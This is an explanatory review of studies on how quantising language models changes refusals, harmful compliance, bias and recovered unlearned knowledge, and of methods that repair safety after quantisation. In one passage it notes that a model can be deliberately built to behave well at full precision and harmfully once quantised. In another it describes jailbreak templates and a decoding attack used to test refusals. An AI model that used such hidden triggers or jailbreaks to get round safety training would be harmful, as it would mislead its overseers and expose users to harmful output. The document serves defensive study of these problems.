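*Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) was an early study of safety in compressed models. According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), the study found that compression can make a model refuse less or more, and that moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantised versions of four models. According to *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026), they found that no method was consistently best.

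Results from 2026 studies differ more sharply. In one, refusals fell by as much as 68 percentage points at 4 bits, while in another, harmful answers didn't increase at 4 bits in any of the six models tested. Most of this evidence comes from preprints, and nearly all of it from dense models with at most 9 billion parameters. A large MoE model may react differently to rounding.

### Refusals can disappear while the text stays good

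People who quantise a model often check first whether it still writes well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a good result on that check makes a safety test unnecessary. The study covers six dense models of up to 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and format. Six of these are baselines, 34 are GGUF copies at about 2 to 8 bits per weight, and 11 are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ copies.

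The main quality score, BERTScore, measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Kadadekar calls a copy a hidden danger if this kind of score falls by no more than 2 points while the copy refuses at least 10 points fewer harmful requests. Nine copies met this definition, and a tenth (Mistral at Q2_K) just missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (pp) |
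|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

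All the changes in refusal rate are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each copy was tested on 220 requests. If so, Mistral's GPTQ copy refused 27 fewer requests than the original.

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies are hidden dangers. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of a smaller Qwen model lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. GGUF copies did much better. The next table gives the largest change in refusal for each format, in either direction, this time as labelled by a judge (the model Gemma 3 12B):

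| Format | Copies | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The largest GPTQ loss is 68 points in one table and 51 in the other because the tables use different measures of refusal. One Q4_K_M copy also failed the study's wider safety checks, so Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest format that held up on all six models, but still recommends testing it.

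The figures for Llama 3.2 1B are doubtful because its quality score rose by more than 8 points, and rounding a model's weights shouldn't cause a gain that large. Perhaps the copies differed from the baseline in something besides their weights, such as the software or the prompt template. Or perhaps the original refused some harmless questions in the quality test that the copies answered. The losses on Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B are more believable because they came without such a jump in quality, and they are still large, at 12 to 23 points.

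Kadadekar is the study's only author, and no people labelled the answers. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 of them and agreed with the first judge on 89.9%. None of the ten copies in the first table changed category, but Kadadekar acknowledges that two language models can make the same mistakes.

The study also correlated quality with safety within each of the six models, for 36 pairs of measures. In every pair, quality and safety moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, six models would split like this on any given pair about 97% of the time. The result therefore shows that none of these quality scores is a reliable guide to safety, but it doesn't show that the relationship really reverses from model to model.

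Measuring the models' internals didn't identify the dangerous copies either. The refusal direction hardly changed in any quantised copy, and its cosine similarity to the original was always above 0.97. The model's uncertainty about its first token didn't separate dangerous copies from harmless ones. The neurons that react most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was also true in harmless copies. Changes in how a copy words its refusals were more informative.

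All this damage is accidental, but Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can deliberately produce a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once quantised.

### Different results for the same two models

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, and Prosvirnin and colleagues both tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version answered:

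| Model | Source | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Agnihotri and colleagues | 14.7% | 13.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Prosvirnin and colleagues | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Agnihotri and colleagues | 56.7% | 59.8% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Prosvirnin and colleagues | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.8% |

Agnihotri and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B requests to deceive somebody. The 16-bit model complied with 42.7% of them and the 4-bit copy with 53.7%. Each test on this model used 300 requests. If quantisation had no effect, a difference at least as large as this one would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time. For the rise in harmful answers, from 14.7% to 19.0%, the equivalent figure is about 16%. Both calculations treat the two versions' answers as independent samples. Comparing the answers request by request would be more sensitive.

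The result for deception is therefore stronger than the one for harmful requests. However, it is the largest difference among six safety comparisons on this model, and the largest of several differences tends to overstate the real effect. An AWQ copy, also at 4 bits per weight, complied with 45.3% of the deceptive requests and 11.0% of the harmful ones.

A second run gives more evidence of a rise in harmful answers. It used 426 requests from the same collection, SORRY-Bench, and the collection's own judge. The rate of harmful answers rose from 35.9% for the full model to 44.1% for the quantised one, a difference that chance alone would produce only about 1% of the time. But the full model's rate was more than twice its rate in the first run. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute this gap between runs to the judge. If they are right, the choice of judge affects the measured rate more than quantisation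 does.

### When the copy stops making sense

The judge labelled 77.6% of answers from the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B harmful, compared with 56.7% for the original, but many of the copy's answers were nonsense. Agnihotri and colleagues called an answer incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. By this measure, 42% of the copy's answers were incoherent, compared with 3% of the original's. When a user asked for the meanest possible insult, the copy replied that it wasn't "insinuating" anyone and then kept repeating variations on that word.

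On the test's 450 requests, the copy gave 94 more answers labelled harmful than the original did, and 175 more incoherent ones. The incoherent answers could account for the whole rise in harmful labels, but testing this would require counting how many of them the judge labelled harmful.

Incoherent output can raise or lower a safety score, depending on the judge. A judge that mainly checks for refusals counts an endless loop as compliance, while one that checks for usable harmful information counts it as safe. Prosvirnin and colleagues used a grader of the second kind, trained for the StrongREJECT collection to score how harmful an answer is. That could explain why they found slightly fewer harmful answers from the 4-bit copy of the same model. When Potraghloo and colleagues cut Qwen3-30B-A3B to two experts per token, the scores from two judges differed in a similar way.

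Prosvirnin and colleagues also used a different quantisation method, NF4, while the 4-bit copies in the other study seem to use an evenly spaced grid. Prosvirnin and colleagues didn't report how often their copies repeated themselves, so we can't tell whether NF4 kept the small model coherent.

As with other kinds of compression, multiple-choice tests can miss this problem, so a copy can do well on a truthfulness test even if it can't hold a conversation. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.8% on TruthfulQA, 3 points more than the original. On HumanEval, where the model has to write code, the copy scored 9.2%, compared with 41.5% for the original.

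Prosvirnin and colleagues mainly studied what happens inside the model before it answers. They measured whether words related to danger or refusal, and separately words related to compliance, become more available for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. At 4 bits, their combined score got worse for all three ordinary Qwen3 models, which they interpreted as a loss of safety margin. Yet the rate of harmful answers stayed the same or fell slightly at 4 bits in all six models they tested, including Gemma 2 9B and a Qwen3-4B with refusal removed. The internal change may be an early warning, but they haven't shown that it leads to harmful answers.

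### Refusing harmful medical requests

Twagirayezu and Mitra tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them adapted to medicine, on 450 requests that violate medical ethics. A program counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. At full precision, the models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of the requests, and the choice of model affected the refusal rate much more than the number of bits did.

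GPTQ at 8 bits made little difference. At 4 bits, the clearest change was in Qwen2.5-7B, which refused 37.3% of the requests before quantisation and 30.7% afterwards. The paper reports this fall of 6.6 percentage points as a 17.8% loss, measured relative to the original rate. A fall of this size would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so it isn't strong evidence in a study of five models. Meditron-7B's refusal rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, which could easily be chance, and Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often after quantisation.

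Qwen2.5-7B also kept its medical knowledge better than most of the other models. Its score on MedQA, a set of exam questions, fell only from 59.6% to 58.9%. This agrees with Kadadekar's finding that a quality check can miss a loss of refusals, although the loss is much smaller here. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of this model isn't listed among the hidden dangers, but that is consistent with the result here, because the list includes only falls of at least 10 points and a loss of 6.6 points would not have appeared on it.

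In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B's score on conversations in which the patient needed emergency care fell from 28.9% to 21.2% at 4 bits, while its score on the whole set of conversations barely changed. This result is more worrying, but the evidence for it is weaker because there were only 19 such conversations and each version of the model graded its own answers.

### Bias at 4 and 3 bits

*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) studied bias more systematically. It tested three models at five levels of precision on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a collection designed to reveal stereotypes. A question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which is forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. The model can choose either person or "unknown", and "unknown" is always correct in the part of BBQ that the study used. Each model answered every question five times,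 with some randomness.

They picked out the questions on which the full model never gave the stereotyped answer, and counted how many of them got at least one such answer from each compressed copy:

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | Rise in perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
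| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Running the full model again would also produce a few new stereotyped answers by chance. Judging by the 8-bit column, chance can hardly explain more than about 1%, so the changes at 4 bits look real. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, is a bad guide to this damage. It rose least in Mistral-7B at both 4 and 3 bits, yet that model had the most new stereotyped answers at 4 bits and almost as many as Phi-3.5-mini at 3 bits.

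The selection makes the effect look more one-sided than it is. Questions that start with no stereotyped answers can only get worse, and those that the full model nearly always answered with the stereotype moved the other way, from 95.8% stereotyped answers to 70.6%. The averages over all questions avoid this problem:

| Answer | 16 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| The person who fits the stereotype | 17.5% | 24.2% |
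| The other person | 6.1% | 12.7% |

The last row follows by subtraction from the two figures the paper gives. The share of "unknown" answers fell by 13.3 points, which went in almost equal parts to the stereotyped person and the other person. When the full models named somebody, they chose the stereotyped person 74% of the time, compared with 66% at 3 bits. These averages fit better with one part of Rath and Maliakkal's explanation, that quantised models lose the ability to say they don't know, than with the other, that they fall back on stereotypes from their original training text. The result is still bad for users, because the 3-bit copies give more stereotyped answers in total. On Mistral-7B, the stereotyped share rose above one third, which is more than random guessing would produce.

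An average can hide changes in opposite directions. Rath and Maliakkal cite *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), which found that quantisation reduced accuracy by less than 2% but changed 5% to 16% of the answers. They also cite *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), which found similar hidden changes across ten models and 13 bias tests, and identified the model's uncertainty as a cause. That fits the BBQ results, where rounding seems to make the model switch from "unknown" to another answer when it only slightly favoured "unknown".

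Smaller tests can't detect effects of this size. Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 300 BBQ questions. Its score fell from 42.0% to 39.0% at 4 bits and rose to 44.0% with AWQ, but both changes could be due to chance.

### A quantised mixture-of-experts model

The most direct evidence for MoE models is a check that Potraghloo and colleagues ran alongside their truncation experiments. They wanted to know whether any loss of accuracy weakens refusal, so they took the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen1.5-MoE that Qwen itself released and gave it the same 472 harmful requests. It ran all of its usual experts. The harmful compliance rates were:

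| Presentation of the request | 16 bits | 4 bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.6% | 8.5% | +0.8 pp |
| Template that forbids refusing | 46.6% | 38.1% | −8.5 pp |
| Template that dictates the opening | 79.9% | 68.9% | −11.0 pp |

The first change could easily be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. Under the template that forbids refusing, 17 answers changed from safe to harmful and 57 from harmful to safe. A second judge found a smaller fall in harmful answers, of 5.7 points. The copy also scored 1.5 points lower on MMLU and 3.0 points lower on GSM8K, so it became less capable as well as safer.

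On XSTest, a collection that includes harmless prompts with alarming wording, the copy refused 23.6% of the harmless ones and the original refused 24.0%, so the copy wasn't simply refusing more of everything. It may be worse at following complicated instructions, such as those that make up the jailbreak templates. This would explain why the rate fell under both templates but not on plain requests, though nobody has tested it.

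This result shows that a quantised MoE model can keep refusing harmful requests, and that quantisation and truncation can have opposite effects on the same model. It comes from one model with 14.3 billion parameters and one 4-bit file, so it doesn't show that MoE models in general tolerate quantisation. The result fits Szentmiklossy's finding that quantisation was generally more stable than removing or merging experts.

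Potraghloo and colleagues also used two quantised models in their main truncation tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B with 8-bit weights and Qwen2-57B-A14B with 4-bit GPTQ weights. The results show how truncation affects these copies, but not how the copies differ from their 16-bit originals.

None of these experiments covers an MoE model with 2-bit experts, such as DwarfStar's copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The closest evidence comes from Kadadekar's Q2_K copies of small dense models, where the judge-labelled refusal rate changed by up to 16.4 percentage points. The rate might change less in a copy where only the experts are rounded this heavily and attention stays at 8 bits, but we don't know.

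### Why the results differ

Prasad and Pal (2026) studied quantisation together with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Potraghloo and colleagues cite them for the finding that weight quantisation is close to neutral for most models. This can be true even if a few copies lose most of their refusals, so it doesn't contradict the other studies, which differ in many ways:

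| Source | Dense or MoE, parameters | 4-bit method | How it identified refusals or harm | Effect at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | dense, up to 7B | AWQ, GPTQ | direct count and judge | up to 68 pp fewer refusals |
| Kadadekar | dense, up to 7B | GGUF, Q4_K_M | judge | refusals within 2.7 pp |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | dense, 4B | even grid | judge | 4.3 pp more harmful answers |
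| Agnihotri and colleagues | dense, 4B | AWQ | judge | 3.7 pp fewer harmful answers |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | dense, 1.7B to 9B | NF4 | judge that scores harmful content | 0 to 2.9 pp fewer harmful answers |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | dense, 7B to 8B | GPTQ | refusal phrases | up to 6.6 pp fewer refusals |
| Potraghloo and colleagues | MoE, 14.3B | GPTQ | judge | from 11.0 pp fewer to 0.8 pp more harmful answers |

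Quantisation tends to harm small models more. Llama 3.2 lost about three times as many refusals at 1 billion parameters as at 3 billion, and Qwen3 became incoherent at 1.7 billion but not at 4 billion. But size explains only part of the difference between models. At 3 bits, Mistral-7B gave new stereotyped answers to three times the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B did, though the two are about the same size. For MoE models, it isn't clear whether total or active parameters should count as the size. Finding out would require comparing them with dense models that match each count.

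GGUF's Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store weights in roughly 4 bits, but in Kadadekar's study Q4_K_M changed refusal rates by less than 3 points, while AWQ and GPTQ changed them by more than 50. Q4_K_M keeps some matrices at higher precision, which should help, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, especially as AWQ did less harm than an evenly spaced grid in Agnihotri and colleagues' tests. GGUF copies also run in different software from AWQ and GPTQ copies, so a difference in prompt templates could contribute.

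**Calibration.** Twagirayezu and Mitra calibrated GPTQ on 128 samples of WikiText-2, a set of encyclopaedia articles with no examples of a model refusing a request. When they used medical exam questions instead in a separate experiment, the MedQA score of the 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B fell from 53.1% to 26.9%, close to guessing. Another model's score on a second exam, MedMCQA, rose from 26.0% to 56.1%, twice its score before quantisation. Quantisation can't add medical knowledge, so these swings probably reflect how well the copies stuck to the required answer format. Still, the results show that the choice of calibration text can greatly change a copy's behaviour at the same number of bits. Twagirayezu and Mitra did not report refusal rates for these recalibrated copies.

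For one of Kadadekar's copies, Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, phrase matching and the judge gave refusal rates that differed by 65 percentage points. Prosvirnin and colleagues describe how such gaps can arise. They tested a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, which usually points out that a request is illegal and suggests something else instead of flatly refusing. Phrase matching found no refusals, and the StrongREJECT grader labelled 34.5% of the answers harmful, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. They suspect that the grader wrongly labels some of the safe suggestions as harmful instructions. If quantisation changes how a model phrases its refusals, the scores from a judge with this weakness may indicate a change in safety that has not happened.

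Test results can depend on the prompts. The 4-bit copy of Qwen1.5-MoE behaved like the original on plain requests but not when they were placed in a jailbreak template. Agnihotri and colleagues put five worked examples before each request in their main test on Qwen3-4B because this made the model's answers more coherent. People who chat with a model at home rarely do this, so a copy may be less coherent in ordinary use than in the test. Compliance on Qwen3-4B also rose more for the deceptive requests, whose harmfulness was more ambiguous, than for the harmful ones. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantisation affects subtle judgements first, which would also fit the loss of "unknown" answers on BBQ.

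### Rounding the KV cache

Programs such as llama.cpp can also quantise the KV cache. At 4 bits, this would shrink the cache for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at full context length from about 8 GB to a little over 2 GB. The weights stay the same, but the model works from rounded versions of the prompt and its answer so far.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines how quantising the KV cache affects safety. Potraghloo and colleagues cite it, along with a benchmark by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), as evidence that compressing the cache can remove refusals while accuracy falls only a little. Compression here includes both deleting some tokens from the cache and rounding its values, which may not be equally harmful.

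The effect of compressing the cache is hard to measure for the same reason as the effect of compressing the weights. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) found that different ways of detecting refusals disagree when the cache is compressed. Its title suggests that the model still refuses but no longer uses the expected phrases.

The precision of the cache is a setting in the program that runs the model, not part of the model file. Two people can therefore run the same weights and get different refusal rates, and a safety test of the file covers only the cache setting the tester used.

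## Why rounding can undo safety training, and methods that prevent it

Late in training, after a model has learned to predict text, developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests. This changes the model's weights, which quantisation then rounds. The refusals may not survive if the changes are too small compared with the rounding steps, or if the quantisation program prioritises preserving something else.

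### Changes smaller than the rounding step

Suppose the grid points are 0.1 apart and safety training moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the copy stores the same number it would have stored without the training. If the 0.1 step comes from a 4-bit grid, an 8-bit grid over the same range has steps of about 0.006. The two values then round to about 0.518 and 0.541, and most of the change survives. This fits the finding that 8-bit copies usually behave much like the original.

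Some small changes survive rounding, though. If stored values are 0.1 apart, a weight that moves from 0.54 to 0.56 crosses a midpoint, and its stored value jumps from 0.5 to 0.6. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, a shift of 0.02 takes a fifth of them across a midpoint. Those weights move by 0.1 instead of 0.02 and the others don't move, so the average shift is still 0.02. Whether the trained behaviour survives depends on whether the jumps together affect the layer's output in a similar way to the original shifts. GPTQ makes this harder to predict because it also adjusts weights to make up for earlier rounding errors.

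### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge, such as private data. Developers try to change the weights as little as possible so that the model keeps everything else, but rounding can undo such small changes.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that models can recover up to 83% of the unlearned information after quantisation, according to Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. Wee and colleagues don't say how much of that information the models retained before quantisation. If a model still had 70% of it after unlearning, quantisation would have added little.

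If the developer removed hazardous knowledge by unlearning, a 4-bit copy might contain more of it than the full model, even though one would expect compression to reduce knowledge. Tests of the full model could therefore understate the copy's dangerous capabilities.

It is less clear that rounding returns a model to its state before safety training. If it did, a copy should move towards the base model (the model before chat training) even on questions where the base model did better. Wee and colleagues report that on the mental-health questions in SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the base Mistral-7B scored 60.4% and the chat version 57.3%. Two 4-bit copies of the chat version scored 49.9% and 48.3%, so they moved further from the base model's score. That looks more like general damage, but it is only one category, and this Mistral model had no explicit safety training.

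### What the quantisation program preserves

For a layer with weights W and inputs X, methods such as GPTQ try to minimise

error = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

where Q stands for rounding. (If the program rounds only the weights, the second Q disappears.) This adds up the squared differences over all outputs, whatever effect they have on the answer. Suppose one way of rounding gives an error of 1.0 and leaves refusals intact, while another gives 0.9 but makes the model answer some harmful requests. The program chooses the second. If the calibration text contains no harmful requests, the measure doesn't register the lost refusals at all.

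Wee and colleagues tested how much the objective matters by quantising Llama 3.1 8B with four different objectives and keeping the rest of the method the same. They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than the weight-only rounding in most model files made for home use. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

| Objective | Output error | MMLU | SafetyBench |
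|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit chat model) | – | 68.3% | 62.6% |
| Squared error | 0.437 | 62.2% | 57.2% |
| KL divergence, all tokens | 0.449 | 62.3% | 58.0% |
| KL divergence, likeliest tokens | 0.457 | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Contrastive alignment loss | 0.456 | 62.7% | 60.1% |

The objective with the smallest output error has the lowest safety score, but the first three scores are too close together to conclude much from their order. The contrastive loss stands out because it recovers about half of what the squared-error version loses on SafetyBench, with almost no effect on MMLU.

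### Contrastive alignment loss

The method starts from a transformation that leaves the unrounded layer unchanged:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

The program can choose the matrix T freely because it cancels out. But it then rounds WT instead of W, so different choices of T cause different rounding errors. Wee and colleagues choose T to minimise

KL(p_chat ‖ p_copy) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_copy)

where the p's are next-token probabilities of the chat model, the copy and the base model, and α is 0.75. The first term pulls the copy towards the chat model, using the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely. The second pushes it away from the base model, using the 500 tokens on which the base and chat models disagree most.

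The push can go too far. Suppose "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only possible tokens, the chat model gives them 80% and 20%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%. Apart from a constant, the loss is then

−0.725 · log p_copy(Sorry) + 0.475 · log p_copy(Sure)

This keeps falling as the probability of "Sure" approaches zero, so the loss is lowest for a copy that always refuses, not for one that matches the chat model. According to the paper, the α = 1 version is lowest when the two match, but the same example contradicts this. In practice, the program can only choose among rounding errors, which limits how far it can overshoot.

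The calibration data are 128 passages from encyclopaedia articles in WikiText-2, with no harmful requests. This makes the method easy to use, but the largest differences between a base model and a chat model on such text may have little to do with refusal. Optimising a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes 26 minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant, the method this one builds on.

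The gain over OSTQuant was 2.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.8 on Llama 2 7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B. The 2.6-point gain is probably too optimistic, because α and the number of tokens were the best of several settings on that same model and test. The score was 60.1% with the best α, but 58.1% with α at 0.5 and 59.0% with α at 1. SafetyBench is multiple choice, so it doesn't test refusal directly. Wee and colleagues also tested Qwen2-7B on harmful requests from AdvBench, and their copy complied least often among the quantised versions.

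### Q-resafe

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, repair a copy after quantisation:

1. The full model and the quantised copy answer the same prompts.
2. The program labels each of the full model's answers as preferred and the copy's answer as rejected.
3. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss, which shows how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in that weight.
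4. It trains the highest-scoring 60% of the weights to favour the preferred answers, and rounds the changes to the copy's format.

The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of safety training. Its loss for one prompt is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

In this formula, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the rejected one. π is the probability the copy now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave that answer before the repair, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one.

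The table shows harmful compliance and conversation scores (MT-Bench) for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, repaired with harmless conversations from a collection called UltraChat.

| Share of weights trained | Harmful compliance rate | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

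The full model complied with 0.3% of the requests and scored 6.65 on MT-Bench. Q-resafe therefore recovers nearly all the refusals, but only by training most of the weights. The paper describes the important weights as a small portion of the model, which these figures don't support. The repaired copy also does better than the full model in conversation, so the training changed more than refusals. At 2 bits, the model still complies with 12.4% of harmful requests after Q-resafe.

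Rounding may not have caused most of the damage. The unrepaired rate of 42.2% is almost the same as the 42.3% for QLoRA, which quantises a model and fine-tunes it, in this case on UltraChat. QLoRA's 8-bit version scored 41.7%, but if rounding were the main cause, 8 bits should have been much safer than 4. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a full-precision model fine-tuned on the same conversations, which would have shown how much of the loss came from fine-tuning.

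Their test with AWQ is better evidence about rounding because AWQ involves no fine-tuning. They used a decoding attack, which varies how randomly the model picks its tokens to get past its refusals. For this test, they didn't retrain the copy but kept the critical weights at 16 bits:

| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful compliance, range over six decoding settings |
|---|---|
| Full model | 18.2–29.8% |
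| 4-bit AWQ | 30.3–42.4% |
| 4-bit, critical weights kept at 16 bits | 18.4–30.6% |

The protected copy stayed within 1.3 points of the full model at every setting. The paper also compares AWQ's 42.4% with the full model's 0.3%, but the 0.3% comes from a test without the attack, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the effect of quantisation.

### Critical weight protection

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, also keep selected weights at 16 bits, but they choose them differently. A weight's sensitivity is the average squared gradient of a loss. For each weight, they compute

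score = (fairness sensitivity − β · general sensitivity) + (safety sensitivity − β · general sensitivity)

with β = 1. Subtracting the general sensitivity is meant to exclude weights that matter for everything. The fairness loss is the gap between how well the model predicts a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. The safety loss comes from AdvBench, and the two general losses come from Wikipedia and from a set of ordinary instructions. The method uses 128 examples for each and needs no retraining.

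They tested three models with AWQ, keeping the top 60% of the weights at 16 bits. The table gives the share of safe answers to harmful requests in three languages, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite:

| Model and language | Full model | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
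| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |

AWQ did little damage in English, so there was little to repair. The Korean and Arabic results for Llama are strange. In Korean, the protected copy's share of safe answers is more than four times the full model's. One would expect it to fall between the full model and the AWQ copy, because 60% of its weights are unchanged and the rest are rounded. Users may welcome the increase, but protection can't have restored a behaviour that the full model didn't have. Al Hakim and colleagues don't explain the increase.

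They also compared their scoring with Q-resafe's on Llama 3.1 8B. With 20% of the weights protected, Q-resafe's scoring led to fewer harmful answers than theirs on one English test (3.4% against 4.8%) and more on another (9.3% against 6.7%). Their scoring did better on stereotypes, so neither is clearly better overall.

Memory use is a bigger problem for small machines. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 averages 11.2 bits per weight, not counting the record of which weights are kept at 16. For Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, that is 556 GB, compared with 199 GB at 4 bits. An ordinary 8-bit copy would be smaller, at 397 GB, and probably closer to the full model. Protecting only 20% of the weights averages 6.4 bits, or 318 GB. On the two English tests of harmful requests, Llama did about as well with 20% protected as with 60%, but Kadadekar's 6-bit GGUF copies also kept their refusals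 without protection.

### Q-realign

Q-realign tackles a different problem. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, start with a model that has lost refusals through fine-tuning and use quantisation as an opportunity to bring them back. In a well-trained chat model, harmless and harmful requests produce clearly different vectors inside the model, and fine-tuning makes them more alike. The method separates them again:

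1. For each layer of the original chat model, it trains a simple linear classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using 500 of each. The classifier computes a score w·h + b from the layer's vector h, and a higher score means more harmful.
2. It quantises the fine-tuned model one layer at a time and adjusts how the program scales and clips the numbers before rounding.
3. For harmless requests, it minimises the usual output error.
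4. For harmful requests, it minimises log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), which pushes the vector further to the harmful side.

The second stage uses 150 harmful and 50 harmless requests. It takes 1.4 GPU hours for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A6000, or about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090. It needs only 7 GB of GPU memory because it handles one layer at a time.

In one test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples. The fine-tuned model complied with 44.2% of harmful requests. Quantizing the model with Q-realign to 8-bit weights and activations lowered this to 8.7%, while the MMLU score fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the compliance rate was 13.6% and the MMLU score was 45.4%.

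With both at 4 bits, only 2.9% of the answers counted as harmful, but MMLU fell to 28.4%, close to guessing. Tan and colleagues say the low rate is meaningless because the model no longer writes coherent answers. The same happened when they calibrated only on harmful requests, because nothing in the objective then preserved ordinary abilities. They didn't test whether the method can restore refusals that rounding itself removed.

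### Restoring the full model or adding refusals

A copy that refuses everything would do perfectly on a test of harmful requests, so a lower harmful compliance rate doesn't prove that a remedy has restored the full model. The four remedies also differ in what they try to match:

| Remedy | Data | Reported cost | Treatment of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive alignment loss | 128 encyclopaedia passages, plus the base model | 4 extra minutes | no special treatment |
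| Q-resafe | prompts answered by the full model and the copy | 1.2 GPU hours | favours the full model's answers if the prompts include such requests |
| Critical weight protection | 128 examples for each sensitivity | no retraining, but far more memory | keeps the weights they depend on |
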